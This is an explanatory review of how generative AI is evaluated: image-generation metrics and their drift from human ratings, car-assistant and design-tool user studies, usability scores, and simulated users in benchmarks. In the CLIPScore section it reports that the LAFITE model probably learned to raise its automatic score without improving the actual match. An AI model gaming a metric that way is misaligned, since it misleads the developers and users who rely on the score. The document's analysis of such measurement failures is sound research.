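The models in these two experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and most treated every prompt as a new request, so a prompt meant to fix the colour of a hat could also change the face. Newer systems can take the previous picture and a correction, such as "make the hat green", and keep the rest of the picture the same. This should make repeated attempts more useful.

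In *The Image Reconstruction Game*, Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues (2026) tested two image generators, Google's Gemini 3.1 Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. A language model, either GPT-5.2 or the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B, described a target picture to the image generator. It then compared the result with the target and sent corrections, for up to 10 turns. The targets were photographs, simple shapes, geometry diagrams, function graphs and three kinds of chart.

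Corrections tended to help with Gemini but not with GPT-Image-1.5, whose final pictures were on average no closer to the target than its first, or slightly further away. When GPT-5.2 directed GPT-Image-1.5, the last picture scored lower than the first in about a third of the games. Some of these apparent declines may be errors, because the scores came from automatic judges, which were more lenient than human raters and agreed with them only weakly about which picture was closer.

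Message length also affected how much the corrections seemed to help. When Hakimov and colleagues limited GPT-5.2 to 10 tokens (words or parts of words) per message, the first picture was sparse and later ones improved visibly. With 200 tokens, the final picture was better than with 10, but the first was already detailed, so corrections had less room to improve it and could spoil more of the details. A study that reports only improvement between attempts could therefore favour a system that starts badly. The same caution applies to the 62% figure in Vafa and colleagues' study.

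The quality of the instructions made more difference than the choice of generator. Pictures directed by GPT-5.2 scored about one point higher out of 10 than those directed by Qwen. But GPT-5.2 is unusually persistent and can give coordinates for a graph, so its results don't show how well people would do. Neither generator made the target pictures, so a poor geometry diagram might mean that the generator couldn't draw it at all.

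People who use these editors still find the wording difficult. In *OnomaCompass* (2026), participants used Nano Banana to create and edit textures. They valued the control it gave them when they could say clearly what they wanted, but described putting a texture into words as the main burden. Some also found the chat too linear, because each picture followed from the one before and they had no set of alternatives to choose from, which Vafa and colleagues' interface does provide.

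Another approach is for the system to ask about whatever the user left out. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, tested this with 76 people in 456 sessions. Participants saw a photograph, wrote a request for a similar picture, and answered up to 15 questions from an assistant, stopping whenever they liked. The assistant then wrote a full description, and an image generator produced one picture from it. In half of each person's sessions, the assistant was an ordinary small language model, and in the other half it was the same model after training to ask more useful questions.

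The trained assistant's pictures were significantly closer to the photographs, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time. Both assistants used the same image generator, so better producibility can't explain the improvement. In tests where language models played the users, the trained assistant recovered 78.2% of the details missing from a request, compared with 27.7% for the untrained one. When neither could ask questions, both recovered only about 14%, so the training had made the assistant better at asking rather than guessing, which may explain its better results with people.

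In this study, people could not respond to the finished picture, and in the reconstruction game no person gave the instructions, so neither experiment shows the size of the steerability gap for someone using a current editor. Researchers could measure it by sampling goal pictures from the editor itself, as Vafa and colleagues did, and having people try to reproduce them by giving the editor instructions in conversation. Participants should be able to return to an earlier picture and submit the one they think is closest to the goal.

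## Image generation: when automatic scores part from human ratings

Steerability studies test whether a user can get a particular picture. Most evaluations of image generators are simpler and test whether a picture matches its prompt and looks good. People can judge both, but this takes time and money. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 papers on image generation and found that 17 relied on automatic scores alone. Such scores can agree with human ratings at first and mislead later. GenEval, one of the most popular, came within about three percentage points of human ratings for the models of its time but underrated a 2025 model by 17.7 points.

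### How the automatic scores work

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), compares a set of generated pictures with a set of real photographs. A neural network called Inception turns each picture into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. The evaluator then calculates

FID = |μᵣ − μ_g|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

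where μᵣ and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated sets, Σᵣ and Σ_g describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID means that the two sets are more alike. The prompts don't appear in the formula, so a model that drew a superb cat whenever someone asked for a dog, and a superb dog for every cat, could still get an excellent FID.

FID isn't a reliable guide to realism either. Otani and colleagues had crowd workers rate pictures that four models made from 1,000 captions. CogView2 had the best FID, but the workers put it third for realism, behind Stable Diffusion and GLIDE, which had the worst FID of the four.

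*CLIPScore* (2021) proposed a way to judge captions for existing pictures, and researchers later applied it to generated ones. The neural network CLIP turns the text and the picture into two vectors, c and v. The score, which *Evaluation of Multilingual Image Captioning* (2025) describes as a rescaled cosine similarity, is

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and a cosine of 0.312 gives a score of 0.78, which was Stable Diffusion's average in the study by Otani and colleagues. Real photographs with their own captions averaged only 0.76, while a model called LAFITE averaged 0.82. But people rated the match between caption and picture at 4.78 out of 5 for the photographs and 3.73 for LAFITE. LAFITE's developers had used CLIP in its training, so the model had probably learned to raise the score without improving the match.

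CLIPScore also doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing from the picture. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaces the single number with a series of checks. Its 553 prompts come from templates, such as "a photo of three apples". An object detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, draws a box around each object it recognises. If the prompt names a colour, the program cuts out the object, greys out the background and uses CLIP to choose among colour names. If the prompt names a position, the program compares the centres of the boxes. A picture passes only if every check succeeds.

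Question-answering scores use a vision-language model, which accepts both text and images. In TIFA, a language model turns the prompt into questions with known answers. The vision-language model answers them from the image, and the score is the share it gets right. VQAScore instead uses a single question, and the score is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the image shows the prompt.

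Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* that when language models generate questions from a prompt, they can skip parts of long prompts and ask about things the prompt doesn't mention. For "A bridge with no cars on it", one question-based score gave pictures from four models 0.25 out of 1, probably because one question was whether there were cars. People who checked the same pictures against each word of the prompt gave all four full marks.

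| Score | What it checks | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Whether a set of pictures resembles real photographs | The prompts |
| CLIPScore | Whether picture and prompt are broadly similar | Most errors in number and position |
| GenEval | Objects, numbers, colours and positions | Beauty, style and actions |
| Question answering | The answers to questions about the prompt | Anything the questions leave out |

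### GenEval against people, in 2023 and 2025

Ghosh and colleagues checked GenEval against 6,000 human annotations of 1,200 pictures. It agreed with the annotators 83% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore, with a pass mark tuned for each task, reached 80% overall but was 22 points worse than GenEval on counting. A third of the pictures came from a search of an existing web collection rather than from a generator, and GenEval's detector, which was trained on photographs, may have been more accurate on those pictures.

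In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with eight models released over about three years. Each model made one picture for every GenEval prompt. Six also made a second set from longer versions of the prompts, because developers now often have a language model add detail to a prompt before the picture is generated. Three annotators judged whether each picture matched the original prompt, and the study used the majority answer. They also answered a separate question about quality, which helped them distinguish ugly pictures from incorrect ones. The study collected 23,226 annotations, and all three annotators agreed on 85.1% of the pictures.

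| Model, original prompts | GenEval score | Human score | GenEval's error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% | +2.4 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% | −3.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 69.8% | 75.2% | −5.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 69.6% | 77.0% | −7.4 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% | −10.1 |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% | −8.9 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% | −11.0 |
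| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% | −17.7 |

Papers on new models often report gains of two or three points, so errors of this size can change which model looks best. Bagel scored 3.4 points higher than Gemini on GenEval, but human annotators put Gemini ahead by 5.4 points. The errors also hid that the test had become too easy. When human annotators judged images made from the longer prompts, the four newest models all scored between 94.8% and 96.7%.

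Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. They attribute it to generated pictures having come to look less like the photographs the detector was trained on. In COCO, dining tables usually have chairs or people around them, and the detector missed a table in an image generated by Bagel. It also labeled a toothbrush above a bus as a bird, probably because COCO's toothbrushes are mostly in bathrooms or in people's hands.

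But much of the error could have appeared even if the detector had handled the new pictures as well as the old ones. Suppose a judge fails 17% of correct pictures and passes 17% of wrong ones, in line with GenEval's original 83% agreement. If a model gets a share h of its pictures right, the judge reports

0.83h + 0.17(1 − h)

For Stable Diffusion 2.1, h is 0.425 and the formula gives 45.1%, close to GenEval's 44.8%. The two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. Gemini makes so few wrong pictures that hardly any can pass by mistake, and the formula gives 78.4%, which is 14.7 points too low. For the four newest models, the formula predicts an average error of 12.4 points, compared with 11.9 in the table.

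The real error rates can't have been constant, because GenEval's error was much larger for Gemini than for Qwen-Image, although people gave the two almost the same score. The table and toothbrush examples also show that unfamiliar pictures caused some of the failures. Still, the calculation suggests that a judge can go out of date without getting any worse, if it makes more mistakes than the models it scores.

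A later audit also found many false failures. *EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) tested a program that checks each picture against its prompt and then edits or redraws it. GenEval failed 227 of the program's pictures, but GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them (84%) met the prompt. GPT-5.5 is itself a model and may have been too lenient. It also reviewed only the failures, so the audit doesn't show how many wrong pictures GenEval passed. Still, the human study makes a high rate of false failures plausible. GenEval failed 24.6% of Gemini's pictures and its score was 17.7 points too low, so at least 72% of those failures (17.7 ÷ 24.6) must have been wrong.

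Researchers have kept using GenEval. *RAISE* (2026), published after the drift study, reports a GenEval score of 0.94 and describes the test as strongly correlated with human judgement.

### A harder test with a different judge

GenEval 2, the replacement by Kamath and colleagues, has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 elements. An element is an object, a number, an attribute such as "striped", or a relation such as "chasing". Only half of the 40 objects come from COCO. One of the longest prompts is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants".

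Human annotators checked each element of the prompts. Gemini got 84.4% of the elements right, but only 31.0% of its pictures had every element right. For prompts with ten elements, that share was 4%. It would be about 18% (0.844¹⁰) if every element had an independent 84.4% chance of being right, but long prompts contain more of the numbers and relations that models often get wrong.

The new judge, Soft-TIFA, asks a vision-language model one question for each element. The questions come from templates, like the prompts, so none of the elements goes unchecked. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gives to the right answers, the score for the whole prompt is their geometric mean:

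(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Given the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", Flux.1-dev drew the wrong number of bicycles and the wrong number of cows. The right answers to five of the seven questions about the picture each had a probability of 0.99, but the right answers to the two counting questions had probabilities close to zero. The ordinary average of the seven probabilities is 0.71, while the geometric mean is 0.01, which is a more fitting score for a picture that doesn't match its prompt.

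Given one correct and one incorrect picture, Soft-TIFA scores the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. It also ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did. But its scores aren't percentages of correct pictures. Gemini's average score was 44.6, while people found 31.0% of its pictures correct, so reading the score as a success rate would overestimate the model by 13.6 points. On verbs, Soft-TIFA was far too strict, giving the four newest models 31.4 on average where people gave them 65.0.

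A better score on GenEval 2 doesn't guarantee pictures that people prefer. Mun and colleagues tested a program that raised one generator's score from 34 to 71. They then showed 25 volunteers the program's pictures paired with the generator's first attempts at 200 other prompts, without saying which was which. Counting ties as half, the volunteers chose the program's picture 54% of the time for matching the prompt and 51% for quality, and neither result was statistically significant. The prompts were different, so the gain on GenEval 2 may well be real, but there is little sign that it carried over to the volunteers' choices.

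Vision-language judges also appear to become less reliable as new image generators come out. Kamath and colleagues ran VQAScore with three models from the same family, released in August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025. Each model did well on pictures from generators that predated it and less well on pictures from newer ones. Soft-TIFA declined less, perhaps because a question about one object is easier to answer in an unfamiliar picture than a question about the whole prompt.

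### From matching a prompt to expressing a feeling

Checking whether a picture matches its prompt, for example by counting apples, is simpler than judging whether it is beautiful. In *FlagEvalMM*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) had three people rate each picture and compared their ratings with automatic scores. The correlation was 0.76 for how well the picture matched the prompt, using VQAScore, and 0.59 for aesthetic quality, using a model trained to score it.

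Even 0.59 may overstate how useful the automatic scores are for choosing between models. Across the nine models that He and colleagues list, the average automatic and human scores have a correlation of only about 0.3 for prompt match and roughly zero for aesthetics, so the published figures probably describe individual pictures. DALL-E 3, for example, had the highest automatic score for aesthetics but came fifth in the human ratings. Nine models are too few to measure a correlation well, though.

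Automatic scores had almost no correlation with human ratings when people judged pictures of their own distress. He and Qian (2025), in *Human-Centred Evaluation of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, interviewed 20 Chinese students at UK universities and chose five descriptions from each interview. GPT-4o expanded every description in four ways, for example as an illustrator or a photographer might, and made a picture from each version. The students rated how much the 400 pictures would help them express their feelings to others. The rank correlation between their ratings and an automatic measure of text-picture similarity was 0.03.

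Part of the reason is that the automatic measure compared each picture with GPT-4o's expanded text, not with the student's own words. If that text misrepresented the feeling and the picture matched the text, the picture would get a high automatic score and a low rating from the student. A comparison with the students' own words would be fairer, but it probably wouldn't solve the problem, because only the student could judge which picture felt right. One student described friends huddling together like little rabbits to keep warm. Of the pictures based on GPT-4o's interpretation of that sentence, the student rated one very helpful and another only slightly helpful.

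The three correlations come from different scores, pictures and questions, so the fall from 0.76 to 0.03 doesn't measure the effect of purpose alone. Still, one would expect a fall, because the text contains less and less of what people are judging.

### How the rating form changes the human result

All these comparisons treat human ratings as the standard, but the ratings depend on how researchers collect them. Wiles and colleagues gathered more than 100,000 annotations of pictures from four models, using four forms. Depending on the form, raters scored a picture from 1 to 5, marked which words of the prompt it showed, answered yes-or-no questions about it, or chose the better of two pictures. The table shows the average results from the first three forms, on a scale from 0 to 1, for about 1,000 prompts from existing collections.

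| Model | Score from 1 to 5, rescaled | Word by word | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Muse | 0.61 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 beat Imagen on the first two forms but lost to it on the third, and also lost when raters saw the two models' pictures side by side. All four differences were statistically significant, so a researcher who used only one form could have reported a significant win for either model, depending on the form.

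Some prompts are hard to judge whichever form raters use. Raters can't easily say whether a picture shows a bottle of Irn-Bru if they have never seen one, or whether a sculpture is "futuristic". Wiles and colleagues had also written a second set of about 1,000 prompts, each aimed at a particular skill. When they kept only the 725 of these on which raters mostly agreed, the models ranked in the same order on all four forms. But these 725 prompts may be easier and less like what people ask for.

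Wording and recruitment also affect human ratings. In a pilot, Otani and colleagues replaced the labels on ordinary five-point scales with more specific ones, such as whether a picture looked AI-generated or real. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for realism and from 0.07 to 0.26 for prompt match. Restricting the task to workers in English-speaking countries lowered Stable Diffusion's average realism rating from 3.81 to 2.83 out of 5. The less restricted group had worked faster and agreed with each other less, so its higher ratings may have come from inattention.

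The rating form also affects how closely an automatic score correlates with human ratings. Wiles and colleagues developed a question-answering score whose correlation was 0.58 when people gave scores from 1 to 5 but 0.43 when they marked individual words. The 0.76 in FlagEvalMM might also have differed with another form.

### Which judgements can be automated, and for how long

Automatic judges work best on things that anyone can see and name, such as whether a picture contains a red apple. Even there, the absolute scores don't stay accurate for long. GenEval, which Ghosh and colleagues published in October 2023, was 10 points off for Flux.1-dev, released in August 2024. Rankings can last longer if the models differ clearly. In *MDMR-Bench* (2026), which tests pictures made from several reference images, replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.4 as the judge left the top three models in place but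 reordered some of those below. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.70 between automatic and human choices on 450 pairs of pictures, with most of the disagreement over near ties. It is therefore reasonable to use an automatic judge to discard weak models, but not to choose between two good ones.

People are still needed to judge actions, given Soft-TIFA's results on verbs. It is less clear whether they are needed to judge beauty and originality. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, trained a judge model on the ratings of 80 annotators from art academies and report a rank correlation of 0.92 with human experts. The general-purpose aesthetics score did much worse, but the new judge model reflects the taste of trained artists and will probably need new ratings as styles change. Alibaba also made the benchmark and ranks its own models on it, although its best one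 came only fifth. If a picture has to express someone's own experience, so far only that person can usefully judge it.

Developers can't know in advance how long a judge will remain usable, so they need to check it against human ratings whenever a new generation of models appears. Having three annotators rate each of GenEval's 553 pictures takes 1,659 judgements per model, which a company that trains image generators can afford. The annotators should rate some older pictures in the same session, in case their standards have risen, as chatbot voters' standards did in the study by Chen and colleagues.

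## Car assistants and design tools: what makes lab studies hard to interpret

Studies with people can mislead too, even though developers use people to check automatic judges. A participant may give a car assistant a low rating because they dislike its menus or because it made up an answer. In *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, Park and colleagues, most of whom work for BMW, re-examined four of their own lab studies from 2024 and 2025. They found five recurring problems that made the results hard to interpret.

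### The four prototypes

In the first study, 30 people sat in the driver's seat of a parked car and talked to an assistant built on a GPT-4 model. They asked it to plan a route with a stop, control the windows and lights, and explain the car's functions, and chatted with it about a topic of their choice. For half of the session, they did a tracking task on a screen in front of the car, which imitated the mental load of driving. The assistant sometimes gave plausible but false replies, known as hallucinations. Adding navigation examples to its hidden instructions reduced the problem.

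The second assistant also received screenshots of the car's central display. In another parked car, 21 people used the assistant to find charging stations, ask about a lake on the map, and explore whatever else was on the screen. Its replies were sometimes late, false or off topic. Some people repeated a command because nothing confirmed that the assistant had received it.

The other two studies tested whether designers could edit a picture by drawing on it, for example with an arrow to show where an object should go. The team first built working software, but it was slow and misread freehand marks, so they replaced it with a paper-style prototype that didn't generate pictures. They observed how seven professional designers marked up images or typed instructions. Thirty designers and design students later used a working version. *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and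 Annotations* (Park, George and colleagues, 2026) appears to report these same two studies in full. The working version took 10 to 15 seconds per edit with one image model and about 45 seconds with another, and repeated edits sometimes altered parts the designer wanted to keep.

### Falling back on familiar commands

People often used the new systems the way they used familiar ones. When participants in the second car study were unsure what to do, they gave the kind of commands they would give a voice assistant at home and made little use of the display. Some designers in both image studies typed their requests because they were used to text prompts. Habit may keep people from trying a new feature, so low use alone doesn't show that the feature is useless.

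Park and colleagues argue that generative AI strengthens this habit. If the same input can produce different results, people can't easily learn what works, so they return to what they know. But the paper-style prototype produced no results at all, so this can't explain what happened there, and habit alone must have been enough.

The habit was also far from universal. In one part of the later design study, people could type, draw or do both. On their first attempt at adding a pattern, 18 of the 30 only drew and the other 12 combined drawing with text, so nobody only typed. To add a new object, 27 combined the two. These participants had practised giving instructions by drawing, which may be why they drew so readily.

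### Realistic prototypes and controlled ones

Researchers testing a prototype can script its replies or have a hidden person play the system, which is known as a Wizard-of-Oz study. Every participant then gets similar treatment, which makes a difference between two designs easier to interpret. But a script also lowers the prototype's fidelity, meaning how closely it behaves like the finished product, because it removes the variation between replies that people have to cope with when they use generative AI.

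The paper-style prototype showed which edits designers would rather draw than type, but not what they would do when the system misread an arrow. Researchers could study this with the working version, but it introduced delays and unexpected pictures that confused people, even though the researchers had warned them about the system's limits.

The team tried a compromise in the working version. Participants had to turn one picture into another through seven edits, such as moving one object and resizing another. A language model read each request, assigned it to one of seven types of edit, and retrieved a prepared instruction for that type. The published example is to add a wavy pattern to the pillow. Participants could also type in their own details.

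This made the results more consistent, but a drawing may have had to convey little more than the type of edit. An ordinary image editor has no advance information that the user wants a wavy pattern on a pillow. Participants may therefore have found drawing more effective than it would be in a commercial product. The researchers loosened these constraints in a later task, where people edited pictures they chose.

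### Not knowing whether the system had understood

Participants in these studies often couldn't tell whether a bad result came from their own input or from the model. In the second car study, false replies made people wonder whether they had phrased the question badly. Some designers blamed an unexpected picture on their own "bad writing".

Both car assistants displayed a transcript of what the person had said. This helped, but people still repeated themselves during long delays because a transcript doesn't show whether the assistant is working on an answer. In the design tool, typed text stayed visible as written, but users couldn't see how the system had interpreted a sketch. This may be why participants trusted typing more. A study that compares typing with drawing may therefore partly measure which gives clearer feedback.

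The researchers sometimes told designers that the model was intentionally exploring several interpretations, and the designers then saw the varied pictures as a feature instead of a fault. If some of those pictures were errors, the explanation would have made people more forgiving, much as a flattering product description raised chatbot ratings in the landing-page experiment.

### What goes into a usability score

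The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a questionnaire that people fill in after using a product. As Brooke explains in *SUS* (1995), it has ten statements, which people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The odd-numbered statements are favourable and the even-numbered ones unfavourable. If xᵢ is the answer to statement i, the score is

SUS = 2.5 × [Σ(xᵢ − 1) over odd i + Σ(5 − xᵢ) over even i]

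Each statement contributes 0 to 4 points, and the score runs from 0 to 100. The table gives a hypothetical example of two people who use a car assistant with the same screen and controls. For the second person, the assistant names a charging station that doesn't exist.

| Statement, shortened | Answer, no hallucination | Points | Answer, hallucination | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. I would use it often | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
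| 2. It is needlessly complex | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. It is easy to use | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4. I would need technical help | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5. Its functions fit together well | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 6. It is too inconsistent | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 7. Most people would learn it fast | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 8. It is cumbersome | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 9. I felt confident using it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10. I had to learn a lot first | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
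| Total × 2.5 | | 75 | | 57.5 |

The average SUS score for more than 500 products is 68, according to Lewis and Sauro's *The User Experience of AI-Based Chat Software* (2025), a report for the research firm MeasuringU. One person therefore rated the same interface above average and the other rated it below.

In the User Experience Questionnaire (UEQ), people rate a product between pairs of opposite words. The short version used for the design tool has eight pairs, each with seven positions that researchers convert to a scale from −3 to 3. Four pairs, such as confusing and clear, concern practical quality, and the other four, such as boring and exciting, concern how stimulating the product is. A mark one position short of "clear" becomes +2, and the score is the average over the pairs.

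Park and colleagues found in interviews that hallucinations and delays had often influenced the SUS scores in the second car study. They argue that both questionnaires assume a system that behaves consistently, so the scores can reflect the model's behaviour instead of the quality of the interface. But the SUS covers the whole system, and its sixth statement is directly about inconsistency. A low score is therefore fair for an assistant that invents charging stations, and is misleading only when researchers treat it as a rating of the menus and buttons. They can't avoid this problem by looking only at the sixth answer, since Brooke warns that scores for individual statements mean little on their own.

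The size of the effect is also unclear, because the team does not report how far the scores fell. In the design study, the researchers attribute some low UEQ scores for drawing to incoherent pictures, but on average drawing scored significantly higher than typing on both kinds of quality.

Surveys of regular chatbot users suggest that accuracy problems don't always lower usability scores. In early 2025, Lewis and Sauro asked 153 US users of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to rate the product from memory. All three had above-average SUS scores that did not differ significantly, although inaccuracy was among the main complaints about ChatGPT and Gemini. MeasuringU repeated the survey with 420 users in May 2026 and added Grok. Scott reports in *You Finally Have a Yardstick for AI Chat* (2026) that the highest and lowest SUS scores were 3.1 points apart, which again was not significant. Accuracy was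 the top complaint about every chatbot except Claude.

The surveys and the car studies may both be right. People who keep using a chatbot have probably learned to tolerate its mistakes, and they rate it based on many conversations. When someone has only three tasks to do in a parked car, a single false reply may ruin one of them.

### Separating interface faults from model faults

Even with a recording of the session, researchers may not be able to tell why something went wrong. Suppose a designer draws an arrow from a lamp to a window. In the working design tool, a language model turned such marks into a written instruction, which an image model carried out. If the lamp doesn't move, the arrow may have been unclear, the language model may have misread it, or the image model may have failed to follow a correct instruction.

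Model faults distort a comparison less if they are equally common in both conditions. In an invented example, designers request pictures by typing or drawing, and a faulty picture lowers a designer's rating by 2 points on a seven-point scale. If both methods produce faulty pictures equally often, the faults add noise, which a larger sample reduces. If 30% of drawn requests but only 10% of typed ones produce faulty pictures, the average rating for drawing falls by 0.4 points relative to typing ((0.30 − 0.10) × 2), and a larger sample does not remove this difference.

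Those 0.4 points should count against drawing for a design firm choosing software today, because the firm has to accept the software's faults. A developer planning next year's product might be able to use a model that reads arrows better, and therefore needs to know how people would rate drawing without those faults.

The input devices caused a similar problem. In the typing condition, people used a mouse to select the area they wanted to change, while in the drawing condition they used a pen, so any advantage of drawing could have come partly from the pen. Park and colleagues acknowledge this in their paper on the design tool, but note that people use such tools this way in practice.

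The time measurements need similar care. Designers took an average of 16.9 seconds to draw how an object should turn and 30.3 seconds to describe it in text. These times ran from the first mark or keystroke until the designer submitted the request, so they did not include the wait for the picture. Drawing a second request would take about 17 more seconds on average, plus a wait of 10 to 15 seconds, which is more than the 13 seconds saved by drawing. The researchers did not measure the quality of the final pictures, so the result shows that drawing a request is faster, but not that drawing gets people the right picture sooner.

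### Remedies and what they cost

Researchers can screen participants for experience with similar systems. For the first car study, the team recruited experienced users of in-car voice assistants, which made it easier to distinguish a user's lack of skill from a fault in the system. They did not screen participants in the second study and found the results harder to interpret. But results from experienced users are weak evidence about drivers who have never used a voice assistant in a car. Researchers can avoid that problem by recording people's experience without excluding anyone, though they then need a larger sample to compare users with different levels of experience.

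A practice phase lets people try unfamiliar features before the real tasks. In the second car study, the introduction used a generic voice command, which did not prepare people to ask about the display. The later design study had a planned 15-minute tutorial with the same kinds of edit as the main tasks, and participants who experimented beforehand became more confident about drawing. The tutorial took up a sixth of the 90-minute session and made the study less like ordinary use, since few people get a researcher's tutorial with new software.

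Logging can help with the attribution problem. Park and colleagues recommend marking every hallucination, failed output and delay of more than three seconds. A program can record the delays, but someone has to check the replies for false statements. Comparing sessions with and without hallucinations, as the team did in the second car study, also has a weakness, because hallucinations do not occur at random. People who ask harder or vaguer questions may get more of them, and those people might have given lower ratings anyway.

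Researchers could learn more from the logs by rerunning requests after the session. If an arrow that failed once works in nine of ten reruns, the participant was probably unlucky. If it fails every time, either the arrow was unclear or the system can't handle that kind of request. Rerunning requests takes little work, but researchers have to do it before the provider changes the model.

Interviews can reveal why people gave a low rating. The team suggests asking participants after each task what they expected and what they think the system understood. This takes time, and participants can't see inside the model, so a designer who blames bad handwriting may be wrong. The questions could also affect the ratings. Brooke says to give people the SUS before any discussion and ask for their immediate response, so the interview should come afterward.

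Separate rating questions about trust, or about whether the result matched the person's intention, are cheaper than interviews, but people may give much the same answer to every question. In ACSI's *AI Platforms* (2026), a US customer satisfaction survey, all eight qualities scored between 72 and 75 out of 100, with interface look and feel and output accuracy both at 74. Users may find the products equally good in every respect, or their general opinion may influence each answer.

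Fallback plans keep a session going when the model fails. In the later design study, people could retry an edit up to three times and then skip it. The team thinks prepared pictures would also have helped. However, a prepared picture hides a failure that an ordinary user would have to deal with, so researchers should still count the original attempt as failed. Even the limit of three attempts changed how people worked, because they knew they would soon have to move on.

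### Evidence from one team

The five problems are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from four short studies by one team. The same researchers designed the studies, took the notes and interpreted them by looking for themes. They mostly describe what participants did without counting how many did it. This is a reasonable way to discover problems, but it does not show how common they are elsewhere. The team also expects some of the problems to fade as models improve and people get used to generative AI.

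Comparisons between the four studies are weak evidence for the remedies. For example, the team recommends describing a system by what it can do. People explored more freely in the car studies, where the researchers did not mention the language model until the end, than in the image studies, where they introduced the system as an AI tool. But drivers talking to a car differ from designers editing pictures in many other ways, any of which could explain this result.

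Park and colleagues did not test whether their remedies work, and they call for studies comparing different introductions, fallback plans and kinds of feedback. Researchers could also test the remedies by building in known faults. They could make a clear and a confusing version of the same car assistant, have half of each version give false replies at a fixed rate, and randomly assign people to the four combinations. Analysts who don't know which combination each person used would then try to identify the faults, either from the ratings alone or from the ratings, logs and interviews together. If the logs and interviews didn't improve the analysts' guesses, they would not be worth collecting for this purpose.

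## Automated tests that imitate users

User studies cost too much to repeat for every new model. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) spent $5.33 on each conversation between a person and an AI maths tutor, and $6.50 on each one in which a person wrote a document with AI. Having a language model play the person cost about ten cents per conversation. Simulated users could offer some of the realism of a user study at close to the price of a benchmark, but in several direct comparisons, AI systems got better results with them than with real users.

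### How a simulated user works

To simulate a user, the evaluator gives a language model a goal, the facts that a person in that situation would know, and a manner of speaking. In τ-bench, a popular test of AI customer-service agents, the goal might be to return an order or change a flight. The simulated customer and the agent exchange messages until the customer ends the conversation. A program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the correct state and gave the customer the necessary information. Other tests use an automatic judge or have the simulated user answer a question at the end.

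In the notation of Dou and colleagues, slightly simplified, the simulated user's message at turn t is a draw from

π(uₜ | I, S, Hₜ₋₁)

where π is the language model, I is the information about the user's situation, S is the style and Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far. The system under test doesn't receive I, so it has to find out what the user wants.

Real users reveal this information gradually. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 16,000 sessions with AI agents and found that 76% had more than one user message. A keyword search found that users corrected the agent in 39% of those longer sessions. It therefore tells its simulated users to write short messages, ask one question at a time and challenge wrong results. Each simulated user also has an occupation, a level of technical skill and a set of background facts, so that it doesn't contradict itself when the agent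 asks for details.

A language model can imitate a user badly. *UserProxyBench* (2026) checks whether simulated users leak information, invent facts or stop too early. These faults may not show in the score of the agent being tested. If the simulated customer volunteers an order number that the agent should have had to ask for, the agent passes an easier test than its developers intended.

### Simulated patients

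Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use everyday language, add no symptoms and keep its messages short. It consulted the same three models and answered the same two questions as the real participants. They ran each of the 30 pairs of model and scenario ten times, which produced 300 conversations.

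| Outcome | Model-alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |
| Right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |

Simulated patients chose the right course of action about as often as the models did alone, so the simulation showed none of the drop in accuracy that occurred with real users. Accuracy in identifying conditions fell by 34 percentage points with simulated patients, compared with at least 60 with real users.

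The simulated patients also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 pairs, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people differ much more. In the maths tutoring study by Dou and colleagues, two people took the same problem to the same model in 34 cases, and in 35% of those cases only one person got the right answer. Running more simulated patients that are nearly identical makes the calculated margin of error smaller but adds little information about people.

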